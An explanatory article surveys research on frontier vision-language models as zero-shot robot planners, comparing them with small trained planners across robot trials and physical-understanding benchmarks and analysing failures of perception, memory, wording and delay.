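# Frontier Vision-Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners for Robots

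## How a general-purpose model directs a robot

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models, for general uses such as answering questions, writing software and reading documents. Roboticists also use them as planners for robots. The model receives pictures from the robot's cameras and a goal in ordinary language, and it answers with what the robot should do next. Researchers call this use zero-shot when the model has had no training on data from the robot or the task.

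Text cannot control a motor directly, so most systems have two levels. The high-level planner takes in the scene and the goal, chooses the next step, and passes it down as a subtask command, a short instruction such as "pick up the cup". The low-level policy turns the command and the current camera images into movements of the arm and gripper. This policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM that engineers have trained further on robot demonstrations to output movements. Google researchers built the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023 with 130,000 demonstrations, as Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

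*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for adding a general-purpose planner to a VLA that can already follow instructions by itself. VLAs learn mostly from short clips and struggle with long tasks, and training on movements often damages the reasoning ability of the original VLM. A general-purpose planner keeps its reasoning ability, but it is slow and expensive to run, so systems query it only occasionally, while the low-level policy updates the movements much more often.

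### One pass around the loop

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) gave real robots the job of clearing a table. For example, the table might hold a paper cup, a fork, and a plate with a crumpled napkin on it, and the goal might be "clear the table; dishes go in the tub, rubbish in the trash can".

The pass begins with camera images, typically one of the whole table and one from the robot's wrist. The harness, meaning the software around the model (prompts, tools, camera views, memory, feedback and stopping rules), combines these images with the goal and usually a record of the steps so far. The model then outputs a command, such as "pick up the paper cup". Choosing the right command takes some knowledge of the world, because a paper cup is rubbish but a reusable plastic one is a dish, and the napkin has to come off the plate before the plate goes into the tub.

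The low-level policy then takes the command, the images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a chunk of movements for the next moment or so. The robot executes the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the policy outputs another chunk under the same command.

Control returns to the planner when triggered by a timer, a separate success detector, or the planner's own estimate, issued with the command, of how long the command would take. The planner then gets new images. If the cup is in the gripper, the right command is "put the paper cup in the trash can". If the cup has tipped over and rolled away, the planner must recognize this from the images and order another attempt. The cycle repeats until the model outputs "done".

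The planner is a probability distribution p(*command* | *images*, *goal*), and the low-level policy is another, p(*movement* | *images*, *command*). The planner passes the policy only the command, not the goal, so the policy will carry out a mistaken command as readily as a sound one. The checking step also matters because the chance of failure grows with each command. Moving four objects takes eight commands, one to pick up and one to put down each object. If every command has a 95% chance of working and nothing catches the failures, the whole job succeeds only 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power).

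### Planning without sight, then with it

The first well-known system of this kind, SayCan, had a planner that took only text as input. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) connected PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a menu of skills with text labels such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". At each step, PaLM scored every label by how probable it was as the next line of a plan for the user's request.

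PaLM had no information about what was possible from where the robot stood. Learned estimates called value functions supplied it. The team trained these by reinforcement learning on the robot's skills, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that the output approximates the probability that a skill will work in the current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product:

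p(*skill succeeds* | *current state*) × p(*skill label* | *instruction, steps so far*)

Suppose a user reports a spill, and PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the value functions give the first skill 0.05 and the second 0.9. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

The team tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and had human raters judge the results. SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, and the robot carried out 74%. When the team removed the value functions, which served as a crude substitute for sight, correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on eleven instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings. Most failures on the longest tasks happened because PaLM stopped too early, for instance after the robot had brought one of two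 objects.

A value function still gives the planner only one number per skill. In *Look Before You Leap*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the language model to a blind person whose sighted guide does not know what that person is trying to do. An object detector can report an apple, a banana and a blue plate without reporting that the fruit is on the plate. If the wanted object is inside a cupboard, the detector finds nothing and rates the task impossible, whereas a person would open the cupboard. Whether scissors are a hazard or a tool depends on the task, and a detector separate from the planner has no access to the task. Hu, Lin and colleagues argued that a single model given both the image and the instruction should do better in all these cases.

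Their system, ViLa, tested the idea directly. It sent a picture of the table and the instruction to GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with image input, and prompted it for a complete plan. The robot executed only the first step, then ViLa took a new picture and prompted the model again. On eight real-world tasks that required understanding layout or objects' properties, with ten variations each, ViLa's plans succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 13% for a version of SayCan and 20% for Grounded Decoding, a related method. Four further tasks involved disturbances, such as an experimenter taking chip bags back out of the box the robot was packing. On these, ViLa succeeded in 17.5% of attempts on average when it planned only once, from the first picture, and in 90% when it replanned from a new picture after every step.

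The size of the first gap needs some caution because SayCan and Grounded Decoding ran on a different model. OpenAI's interface did not expose the word probabilities they need, so both used Llama 2, with an off-the-shelf object detector in place of SayCan's trained value functions. A simulated experiment in the same paper partly addresses this concern. Without any view of the scene, GPT-4 did no better than Llama 2 (both between 15% and 22% on unfamiliar tasks), while ViLa scored above 80%. The stronger language model alone evidently did not explain the difference, though nobody ran Grounded Decoding on GPT-4. The team also designed the tasks to require sight, so the results give good evidence that planners should see the scene but much less evidence of how well they see it.

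### What the planner has to read from the images

The second matter is physical visual understanding, the ability to get from images the information needed to act. It has several components, and planners have made mistakes in each.

- Which object is which. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that lost to a small trained planner in Hi Robot, sometimes labelled everything in view "plate" or "spoon".
- Where an object is, including its distance. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot around an office. The model judged that a small trash can stood safely to the left of the robot's path. The can was directly in front, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.
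- What state an object is in. In the ViLa experiments the SayCan baseline ordered the robot to pick up a plate that still had fruit on it.
- How to grasp it. A plate usually needs a grip at the edge, and a chopstick lying flat needs the gripper almost on the tabletop. The roboticist Xu Huazhe, whom 母 (2026) quotes in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*, recalls that earlier VLMs could bring an arm near its target and then made only useless motions.
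- Whether the target is within reach. Berman and colleagues asked models to walk the same robot to within a metre of a table. The most common failure was to stop short.
- Whether a step has succeeded. In the office corridors, models sometimes took a turn to be complete when the robot had not yet made it, and then turned again or went the wrong way.

Judging whether a step succeeded is hard even for software built only for that purpose. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) includes a case in which a text-based check passed a step that a video-based check marked as failed.

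### From named skills to direct control

How much these errors matter depends on what the planner has to output. The subtask command is one of several interfaces, which differ in how much of the physical work the general-purpose model has to handle.

| Interface | What the general model outputs | What produces the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Named skills | A choice from a fixed list | A scripted or trained routine for each skill |
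| Commanding a VLA | A subtask command in free wording | The VLA |
| Supervising a VLA | A decision to accept, edit or replace each movement the VLA proposes | The VLA, with the model's corrections |
| Writing code | A program that calls motion and perception functions, and sometimes a VLA | Those functions |
| Direct control | Gripper movements or motor torques | A basic motor controller, or the motors themselves |

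SayCan and ViLa both used named skills, and researchers still use this approach. In September 2026 researchers at Caltech and Stanford presented HomeBody, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model released that month, calls a library of reusable motions on a humanoid robot. The robot gathered coffee bags on a kitchen counter and threw away a milk carton, although 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that the videos are heavily sped up. With a fixed list of skills, the planner avoids many position errors because each skill does its own aiming, but the robot can do only what is on the list.

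A VLA accepts a wider range of commands, provided it understands the wording. The language model can also supervise the VLA's individual movements. In experiments by Berman and colleagues, the VLA proposed each arm movement, and the language model could pass it on, adjust it or substitute its own.

A model that writes code can mix these methods. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, the model's program might bring the arm close to a red block with scripted motions and then call a VLA to lower and close the gripper. The program can also include the checks explicitly. The prompt template in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends dividing a job into perceiving, grasping, transporting and placing, and checking that the gripper has closed on something before continuing.

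Under direct control, the general-purpose model commands the robot without a trained policy in between, so small errors in position can make a task fail. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a frontier model estimated objects' positions in three dimensions. Its average error was about 14 cm with low-resolution images and 9 cm with sharper ones, and either is enough to miss a fork. The models are also slow. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models computed, because balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second and the models managed fewer than one. In July 2026 they found that models controlling the joints directly mostly failed. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra, choosing gripper movements directly, took first place on a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo with an average success rate of 22.48%, according to *An Unexpected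 Robot Policy* (2026).

A success rate depends on the interface that connects the model to the robot as well as on the model itself. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated object-sorting task in 56% of attempts under direct control and in 98% with a different harness.

### What "zero-shot" leaves in

Zero-shot means that the general model was not trained on data from the robot or the task, though the rest of the system may rely heavily on such data. Ahn and colleagues described SayCan's planning as zero-shot, but they had trained the robot's skills in the mock kitchen where most of the tests took place, and the prompt contained example plans. ViLa's prompt had no examples, which its developers called "strict zero-shot", but its five kinds of skill were scripts that people had written beforehand.

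The low-level policy can be even more specialized for the task. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) includes a hybrid in which GPT-6 Astra, used zero-shot, corrects movements proposed by a VLA trained on the benchmark's own tasks. Of the executed control steps, 85.6% followed the VLA's proposals, so most of the movement was not zero-shot.

Some systems also receive information that cameras can't provide. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), a coding agent built on Claude had access to the simulator's internal state. Without any robot demonstrations, it succeeded on 84.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Berman and colleagues gave their models only images and force readings for similar tasks under direct control, and the best model succeeded on 5.5% of attempts. The two set-ups differ in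 other ways, but a planner that can look up the positions of objects avoids much of the work of perception.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists several systems that put recorded demonstrations in GPT-6 Astra's prompt before it acts. Some would still call this zero-shot because the model's weights do not change, but in-context learning is the more exact name. One condition in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* gives the model a correct solution to the same task in a different layout, which tests whether it can transfer the example to a new scene.

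## GPT-4o against a small trained planner

In February 2025, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the robotics company Physical Intelligence compared GPT-4o with a planner they had trained themselves. Both planners directed the same low-level policy in the Hi Robot system. The trained planner had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4o. A human evaluator judged 30% of GPT-4o's commands correct and 76% of the trained planner's.

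A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is harder to identify because only the small planner had trained on these robots, scenes and commands.

### Two policies from one model

Shi and colleagues write the planner and the low-level policy as the pair of distributions introduced earlier, with the robot's state as an added input to the second:

High-level policy: p(*command* | *images*, *prompt*)

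Low-level policy: p(*movements* | *images*, *command*, *robot state*)

The prompt is what the user typed or said, and the robot state is the position of the joints and gripper. Since only the command reaches the low-level policy, the planner must turn a request such as "can you clean up only the trash, but not dishes?" into a series of commands that each make sense without the original request. When a request already matches something the low-level policy has practised, the system could send it directly to that policy, and the planner would add nothing.

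Both policies started from PaliGemma-3B, an open VLM from Google. The low-level policy was π0, Physical Intelligence's VLA, which adds to PaliGemma a component that outputs continuous movements. For the high-level policy, the team fine-tuned PaliGemma to output commands as text. The whole system ran on one or two consumer graphics cards.

The planner ran again whenever one second had passed or the user spoke. It could also produce a spoken reply, which the software removed before passing the command down. Shi and colleagues considered detecting when a command had finished before asking for the next one, but the timer worked well enough. The timer is also simpler for the planner, which only has to match a command to the current picture. If the cup is not yet in the gripper, the right command is the same as it was a second ago.

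### Inventing requests to fit the demonstrations

Operators remotely controlled the robots through whole jobs, such as making a sandwich, and labelled each job only with its overall goal. The team then cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one, for example "pick up one piece of lettuce". A simple program added labels for small corrective motions, such as "move the right arm to the left". The result was a large set of camera images, each paired with the command that a competent operator had in effect carried out next.

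These pairs contain almost nothing about users. Nobody in the recordings asks for a sandwich without tomatoes or objects that a bowl is not trash. To fill this gap, the team gave a large VLM the images, the labeled next skill and the earlier skills in the same recording, and prompted it for something a user might have said that would make the next skill the right response. For a robot about to pick up lettuce, the model might produce "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The prompt listed types of situation to cover, including requests about what not to do, corrections partway through and constraints such as diets. In one example, the model invented a lactose-intolerant user and a reply from the robot that it would leave out the cheese.

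The larger model invents only the requests, so the correct answer in every training example is a command that a robot carried out from that scene, in words that also appear in the low-level policy's training data. The larger model's general knowledge, such as the fact that cheese contains lactose, enters through the requests. Hi Robot's planner therefore depended on a large general-purpose model during training but not while the robot was working. The team trained a separate planner for each job, so each had to cover only a narrow range of objects and commands.

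A planner trained only on the human-labelled data, without the invented requests, still gave commands that fitted the images, but it ignored what the user said. It added pickles that the user had ruled out, and it did not react to "this is not trash".

### The comparison and its scores

The tests used three robots: a single arm, a pair of arms, and a pair of arms on a mobile base. They covered three jobs, including table bussing, the table-clearing job described earlier. In sandwich making, the robot works with up to six ingredients, some soft and easily torn. In grocery shopping, the mobile robot moves items from a shelf to a basket. Most prompts departed from the routine in the demonstrations. Users asked the robot to "bus all the yellowish things" or to fetch something sweet, and they interrupted with remarks such as "I also want some Kitkat".

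The team compared four ways of directing π0. Hi Robot used the trained planner. The second condition replaced it with GPT-4o, whose prompt contained task instructions and a list of the most common skill labels to choose from. In the third, an expert human typed the commands. In the fourth, the "flat" baseline, π0 received the user's request directly.

Each method had 20 trials per job, and the evaluator did not know which method was running. Instruction accuracy is the share of the planner's commands that fitted both the request and the scene at that moment. Task progress is the share of objects that ended up in the right place. The flat baseline produces no commands, so the evaluator scored what the robot appeared to be trying to do. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) gives the scores, in percent:

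| Job | Measure | Flat π0 | GPT-4o | Trained planner | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table bussing | Instruction accuracy | 36 | 35 | 74 | 100 |
| | Task progress | 61 | 63 | 77 | 82 |
| Sandwich making | Instruction accuracy | 34 | 13 | 83 | 100 |
| | Task progress | 42 | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| Grocery shopping | Instruction accuracy | 39 | 41 | 72 | 100 |
| | Task progress | 28 | 72 | 85 | 93 |
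| Average | Instruction accuracy | 36 | 30 | 76 | 100 |
| | Task progress | 44 | 64 | 81 | 89 |

The human's average progress of 89% is a rough ceiling for this low-level policy, since the remaining failures are mostly in movement. GPT-4o fell 25 points short of it and the trained planner 8 points short. GPT-4o still raised average progress by 20 points over flat π0, which has no planner. Most of that gain came from grocery shopping, and GPT-4o made no real difference when clearing tables.

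A robot can make progress on a task even when most of its planner's commands are wrong. In sandwich making, only 13% of GPT-4o's commands were correct, yet the robot got 56% of the way through the task. π0 had learned from demonstrations of complete sandwiches, so it probably did something useful even under a poor command. Repetition may also have lowered the accuracy score, because a planner that runs every second and gets stuck on one mistake is marked wrong each time. GPT-4o may therefore have misjudged fewer than 87% of its separate decisions.

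With only twenty trials, a simple pass rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 points, though the partial credit here probably makes it somewhat smaller. The gaps in instruction accuracy, which range from 31 to 70 points, are too large to be noise. The lead in progress on grocery shopping, 85% against 72%, could easily shrink in a repeat.

Besides labelling everything "plate" or "spoon", GPT-4o made errors about the state of the job. It told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was full, skipped steps, and moved on to the next task too early. When the user changed the request partway through, it often went back to handling every object in sight. One command was "pick up bermuda triangle", so GPT-4o evidently did not always follow the instruction to choose from the list.

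### What the result isolates

Shi and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's results to a lack of physical grounding. That may well be right, but the planners differed in at least four ways that could have affected the results: vision, vocabulary, memory and delay.

Poor vision is the explanation with the most direct support. A planner that outputs "spoon" for every object is not getting the information it needs from the image. The trained planner was trained on images from the same cameras, including close-up wrist views that look quite unlike ordinary photographs.

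Vocabulary cannot explain much of the gap in instruction accuracy. The evaluator graded the command itself, so "pick up the dish" would presumably count as correct when the user wanted the plate cleared, even if π0 responded badly to the word "dish". Poor wording would lower task progress instead, where the gap was 17 points, compared with 46 for instruction accuracy. The list could still have lowered instruction accuracy, because it contained only the most common labels and may have lacked the right command for an unusual request.

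The trained planner also had no memory and received only the current images and the prompt, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain the full-gripper errors. A full gripper is visible in the wrist camera's image, so a planner can avoid that mistake without remembering earlier steps. Memory could matter more when making a sandwich, where the bread hides what is already inside.

Delay is harder to assess because Shi and colleagues report no response time for GPT-4o. The trained planner ran locally, while GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. The skills lasted one to three seconds, so an answer that arrived a few seconds late would have been based on a scene that had already changed, and the evaluator would have marked it wrong.

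The same company ran a related test two months later. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes π0's successor, a single model that does its own high-level planning and then produces the movements. Mobile robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms, with about 40 trials for each way of choosing commands. GPT-4, given a description of the task and a list of the most-used labels, came last. π0.5 with no separate planning step came second, so the robot did better with only the overall goal than with GPT-4's commands.

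In that test the full π0.5 model also outscored an expert human who chose the commands. A person can easily see which object is a plate, so unless the result was luck, some of a trained planner's advantage must come from something other than sight, such as having learned which commands this robot carries out well and how long each takes. In Hi Robot the human stayed ahead, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

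### When the planner's words are not the policy's words

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that VLAs often do not treat words like "plate" and "dish" as near-synonyms, even though these models began as language models. They tested π0 and π0.5 in simulation, changing one word or phrase of a command while keeping the scene and the goal the same. A version of π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of attempts when the command was "switch on the stove" or "fire up the stove", but in only 6% when it was "turn on the stove" and 2% when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate of π0 by 19 points and that of π0.5 by 56 points. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

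The π0 version in this study had already trained on rephrased instructions, which were meant to prevent the problem. The effect of rewording is also hard to predict. Adding "purple" to a command about an eggplant raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Some of the smaller effects may be chance, since Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of phrasings for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons. They found significant differences in 44% of pairs on tasks in that model's fine-tuning data, but in only 5% on other tasks, which is no more than chance would produce. The policy seems most sensitive to wording where it has learned particular phrases along with particular tasks.

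An off-the-shelf planner is at a disadvantage however well it sees the scene, because the policy may fail on a sensible command that is worded slightly differently from its training labels. The planner would then have to work out from the next image why the robot did nothing useful. A trained planner avoids most of this because its commands come from the same set of labels as the policy's training data.

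Changes to either the planner or the policy can help. Watts and Cui scored thousands of phrasings and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Another model then rewrote each instruction once before the robot started. On 12 tasks not used to write the rules, π0's success rose by 16% to 27% in relative terms, with no change to the policy. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), OpenVLA, an open VLA, lost 38 points when its instructions were reworded. After further training of the policy on paraphrases, it gained 2 points from a single paraphrase, while a control not trained on them lost 32.

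Even a policy that handles synonyms well may accept too narrow a range of commands. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) expanded the 38,000 task labels of an existing robot dataset into nearly 2 million commands. As well as subtasks like "reach for the carrot", the policy could now follow simple motions ("move left"), positions in the image ("grasp the object at" a pair of coordinates) and mixtures of these. Gemini 3.0, a general model from Google, then directed the robot through multi-step tasks. It could use every kind of command in one condition and only subtasks in the other, with the same system prompt and the same record of past images and commands in both.

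Gemini did better with the full range of commands. In one case, the robot reached for a mushroom instead of a hammer. When limited to subtasks, the planner could detect the mistake but could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again. With the full range, the planner directed the arm right and up to the hammer's handle.

A related test with a human in place of the planner supports the same conclusion. The robot succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts when the person could use every kind of command. Success fell when the person could use only one kind, and it was lowest with the ordinary task-level instructions that most VLAs train on. The human's eyesight was the same throughout, so the drop came from restricting the commands.

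### MemER: a planner that chooses what to remember

Hi Robot's planner had no memory of what was in a bin once the camera had moved away. In *MemER*, Sridhar, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner that selects images to keep. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, on 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks, and paired it with a fine-tuned π0.5 as the low-level policy.

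About once a second, the planner receives the goal, the last eight frames from each camera (about four seconds of video) and the older frames it has kept, normally no more than eight. It outputs a command and the numbers of any recent frames worth keeping. Because it tends to pick nearly the same moment several times, a short program groups picks that lie within five frames of one another and keeps the median of each group. If the planner has picked frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the program keeps 3 and 10.

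The training targets came from simple rules that a person wrote for each type of step. For example, the last frame of "look inside the center bin" is worth keeping because it shows the bin's contents, but no frame of "reset scooper position" is worth keeping.

In the first job the robot searched three opaque bins for three objects, one at a time, and had to remember what it had seen in earlier searches. In the second it put exact numbers of scoops of peanuts and jelly beans into two bowls. In the third it cleared two shelves, dusted them and put each object back in its place. Over 20 trials of each job, the robot retrieved 59 of 60 objects and was one scoop off in total. With a human planner, it retrieved 58 objects and made no scoop errors. When the planner received only the current frame, as in Hi Robot, the robot retrieved 32 objects and was 61 scoops off.

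Sridhar and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM tuned for embodied reasoning, as off-the-shelf planners. Each took 10 to 15 seconds to answer, but the system needs a new command in less than one second. Both failed completely on the real robot.

To separate delay from judgement, the team ran a second test on recordings. They took trials in which the robot had worked under correct commands, including its pauses and missed grasps, and fed the images to each model step by step. The prompts explained the job, gave the order of steps where there was one, and listed every allowed command and object name. Trajectory accuracy is the share of moments at which the model chose the command that was actually in force. Boundary accuracy is the same measure close to the moments when one command gave way to the next. In percent, with trajectory accuracy first:

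| Job | Trained planner | GPT-5 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object search | 80 / 76 | 15 / 16 | 21 / 23 |
| Counting scoops | 67 / 65 | 43 / 47 | 13 / 14 |
| Dust and replace | 87 / 86 | 67 / 63 | 19 / 22 |

This is a cleaner comparison than Hi Robot's, since neither delay nor an incomplete list of commands can explain the scores. Sridhar and colleagues attribute the off-the-shelf models' errors mainly to memory. The models kept too many useless frames, which then became part of the input for later steps. The prompt for counting scoops allowed seven commands, so Gemini Robotics-ER's 13% is about what random choice would produce.

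The scores still need careful reading, because agreement with the recording is a strict standard. The trained planner agreed only 67% of the time when counting scoops, yet on the real robot it was off by a single scoop in 20 trials. Many of its disagreements must have been harmless, such as changing commands slightly early or late. Training on similar recordings had also taught it where the operators separated one step from the next, which a prompt can't fully convey. GPT-5's 67% on dusting therefore does not prove that it would fail at dusting if it were fast enough, but these factors are much less likely to explain its 15% on object search.

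Fine-tuning also made the planner worse at coping when the robot froze or had to retry. The demonstrations it was trained on contained only smooth, successful work. The team recovered some of the lost robustness by averaging the weights, 80% from the fine-tuned model and 20% from the original. Training on the robot data had evidently weakened some of the original model's general ability.

### Removing the other explanations

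RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that require memory, makes it possible to hold the low-level policy fixed and change only the source of the commands. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, used three sources: Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt and no training, a fine-tuned VLM with 4 billion parameters, and the correct commands taken from the simulator. They did this with two versions of π0.5. One took commands in plain words, such as "pick up the green cube", and the other took the same words with the object's position in the image. The average success rates were:

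| Source of commands | Plain words | Words and position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 23.3% | 11.6% |
| Small fine-tuned planner | 29.0% | 32.7% |
| Correct commands from the simulator | 49.6% | 84.1% |

With plain words, the small trained planner led Gemini by only 6 points. Even perfect commands succeeded only half the time, because words often don't specify which of several identical containers the robot should lift. Positions removed much of that ambiguity, but they had to be correct. With them, the trained planner improved slightly and Gemini's score halved. Dai and colleagues attribute Gemini's errors to the unfamiliar look of the simulated scenes. On a task that involved swinging a cube back and forth a set number of times, however, Gemini reached 45% with plain words and the trained planner 5%.

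The same benchmark gives some idea of how much memory helps. Dai and colleagues built their own version of MemER with the same small VLM and low-level policy. It reached 42.4%, about 10 points more than the planner that was given only the current image and a list of its earlier commands.

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) has since tested GPT-4o more fairly on these tasks. The model chose a skill from a fixed list and pointed to a place in the image. The simulator then carried out the skill on the object nearest that place, using exact knowledge of the scene, and paused while the model computed. This ruled out wording, clumsy movement and delay as explanations for failure. GPT-4o succeeded in 30.8% of 800 attempts, against 90.5% for human players with the same kind of controls.

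The first runs supplied only one frame for every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, which can miss a quick swap of two containers, so Jedlicki and colleagues supplied ten times as many frames on five tasks. They also corrected a misleading line in the prompt for a sixth. GPT-4o's successes on those six tasks rose from 52 in 300 attempts to 61, a difference that could be due to chance. At least on tasks that depend on remembering what happened, GPT-4o was limited mainly by how well it could use the images.

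That limit is less severe in newer models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 77.8% of the 800 attempts under the original conditions and in 92.3% with the same corrections, which raised its successes on the six affected tasks from 173 to 289. The team based the corrections on GPT-6 Astra's own failures, which may favour it somewhat, but the original 47-point gap was measured without them.

Delay remains a problem. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the simulated arm more directly in the same study, each call took 18 seconds on average. Hi Robot's commands each covered one to three seconds of movement, so with a planner that slow, either the robot would have to wait between commands or the low-level policy would have to work much longer on each one.

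## Question tests of physical understanding

Robot trials are slow and expensive, and their scores depend on the whole system as well as on how well the planner understands the scene. In question tests, researchers instead collect pictures of scenes that a robot might face, write questions with known answers, and count how many a model gets right. They can put thousands of questions to dozens of models this way, and failed grasps don't affect the score. However, a good score may not mean that the model will also plan well.

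### Properties, possible actions and constraints

*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, NeurIPS 2025) divides physical understanding into three parts and includes more than 30,000 labels to test them. Properties are facts such as an object's weight or whether a container is sealed. Affordances are the actions an object allows, such as sitting on a chair, climbing on it or putting things on it. Constraints are conditions in a particular scene that stop an action from working. One constraint item pairs photographs from a humanoid robot's cameras with the question "Can you keep the food on the plate?" The expected answer is no, because the plate is upside down.

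The team tested 14 models on properties and 17 on the other two parts, all available by spring 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on properties, 49.4%. The questions typically offered three to five options, so guessing would score between 20% and 33%. On some properties, always giving the same answer would have scored well. For example, annotators labelled 61% of the objects in the web photographs "high density", so always choosing that option would have beaten the best model's 58%. Other scores reflect real ability, such as GPT-4.1's 91% on whether objects were sealed, where the most common label covered only 57% of the objects.

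For affordances, the models had to list what an object can be used for. The best model, Llama 4 Scout, named at least one of the expected uses 40.9% of the time, and almost no model ever named them all. However, some expected uses were ones few people would think to mention, such as "act as weight", the most common label for the humanoid robot's objects.

The models did worst on constraints. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 25.8% on simulated scenes and between 9% and 19% on the humanoid's photographs, depending on the camera. Many models scored close to zero. These scores probably understate what the models understood, because of how the team marked the answers. In one type of scene, the prompt said the user wanted to pick up the red object from the bottom of a stack and asked whether anything prevented it. A second language model judged whether the reply said the object on top might fall.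 A model that sensibly advised moving the top block first could fail this check. In the photographs, all 53 expected answers were "no", so the test couldn't detect a model that reports obstacles where there are none.

Qwen 3's results cast more doubt on the simulated scenes. The published table gives Alibaba's model an average of 3.3%, but its separate scores on those scenes average 31%, higher than Gemini's. Gundawar and colleagues list the version with 235 billion parameters, which accepts only text. If the listing is correct, the top score came from a model that had only the text of the prompt, which already mentioned a stack.

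### Choosing where to grip and where to move

Zhao, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *ManipBench*, examined a more precise skill, choosing where a robot should touch an object and which way it should then move. They wrote 12,617 multiple-choice questions and used them to test 33 models. For most questions about real scenes, software first marked numbered points on the objects and drew a labelled grid over the picture. In one example, where the robot has to open a microwave, each of the four options gives a point to grip and the grid squares where the movement starts and ends. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

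A harder version splits the choice in two. The model first chooses the gripping point, then receives the correct point and chooses the final square, and it scores only if both answers are right. Other questions cover cloth, or simulated tasks such as sweeping and shooting a ball. For a human baseline, 36 volunteers answered 50 to 70 questions of each type. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall:

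| Type of question | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement, Bridge robot data | 25% | 92% | 88% |
| Whole movement, DROID pick-and-place data | 25% | 87% | 98% |
| Grip, then final square, Bridge | 6% | 40% | 83% |
| Grip, then final square, DROID pick-and-place | 8% | 45% | 64% |
| Cloth: general knowledge of folding | 24% | 89% | 85% |
| Cloth: one piece interacting with another | 25% | 62% | 94% |
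| Cloth: how far to move it | 25% | 49% | 100% |

The first four rows show how much the answer options can help a model. On the Bridge data, Gemini chose the right gripping point 92% of the time but the right final square only 43% of the time. When each option contained a whole movement, the wrong options usually started from a wrong point, so a model that recognised the microwave's handle could often find the right answer without working out the path.

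On average, the models scored lowest on questions about shooting a ball (35.7%), then doors and drawers (39.6%), and highest on pick-and-place (52.5%). Gemini matched people on general questions about folding cloth but fell far behind them when it had to judge the effect of a particular pull.

### From naming an action to placing it in space

*ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northwestern University, is designed to find the stage at which a model's understanding of an action breaks down. It uses pairs of pictures from before and after real robot movements and describes each movement at three levels. The high level names the action, such as "put the lemon on the plate". The middle level describes the motion in words, such as "move along positive X direction, rotate clockwise around Z-axis". The low level is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in position,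 three for rotation and one for the gripper. Some questions give both pictures and four possible actions. Others give the first picture, the action and four pictures of possible results.

The study came out in March 2026, but its 34 models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 58.4%, while two trained annotators scored 95.6%. Gemini scored 70.4% on named actions, 43.4% on motions described in words and 61.5% on the seven numbers. The other models also did worst on motions described in words, averaging about 19 points lower than on named actions and 9 points lower than on the numbers. Rotations caused the most errors.

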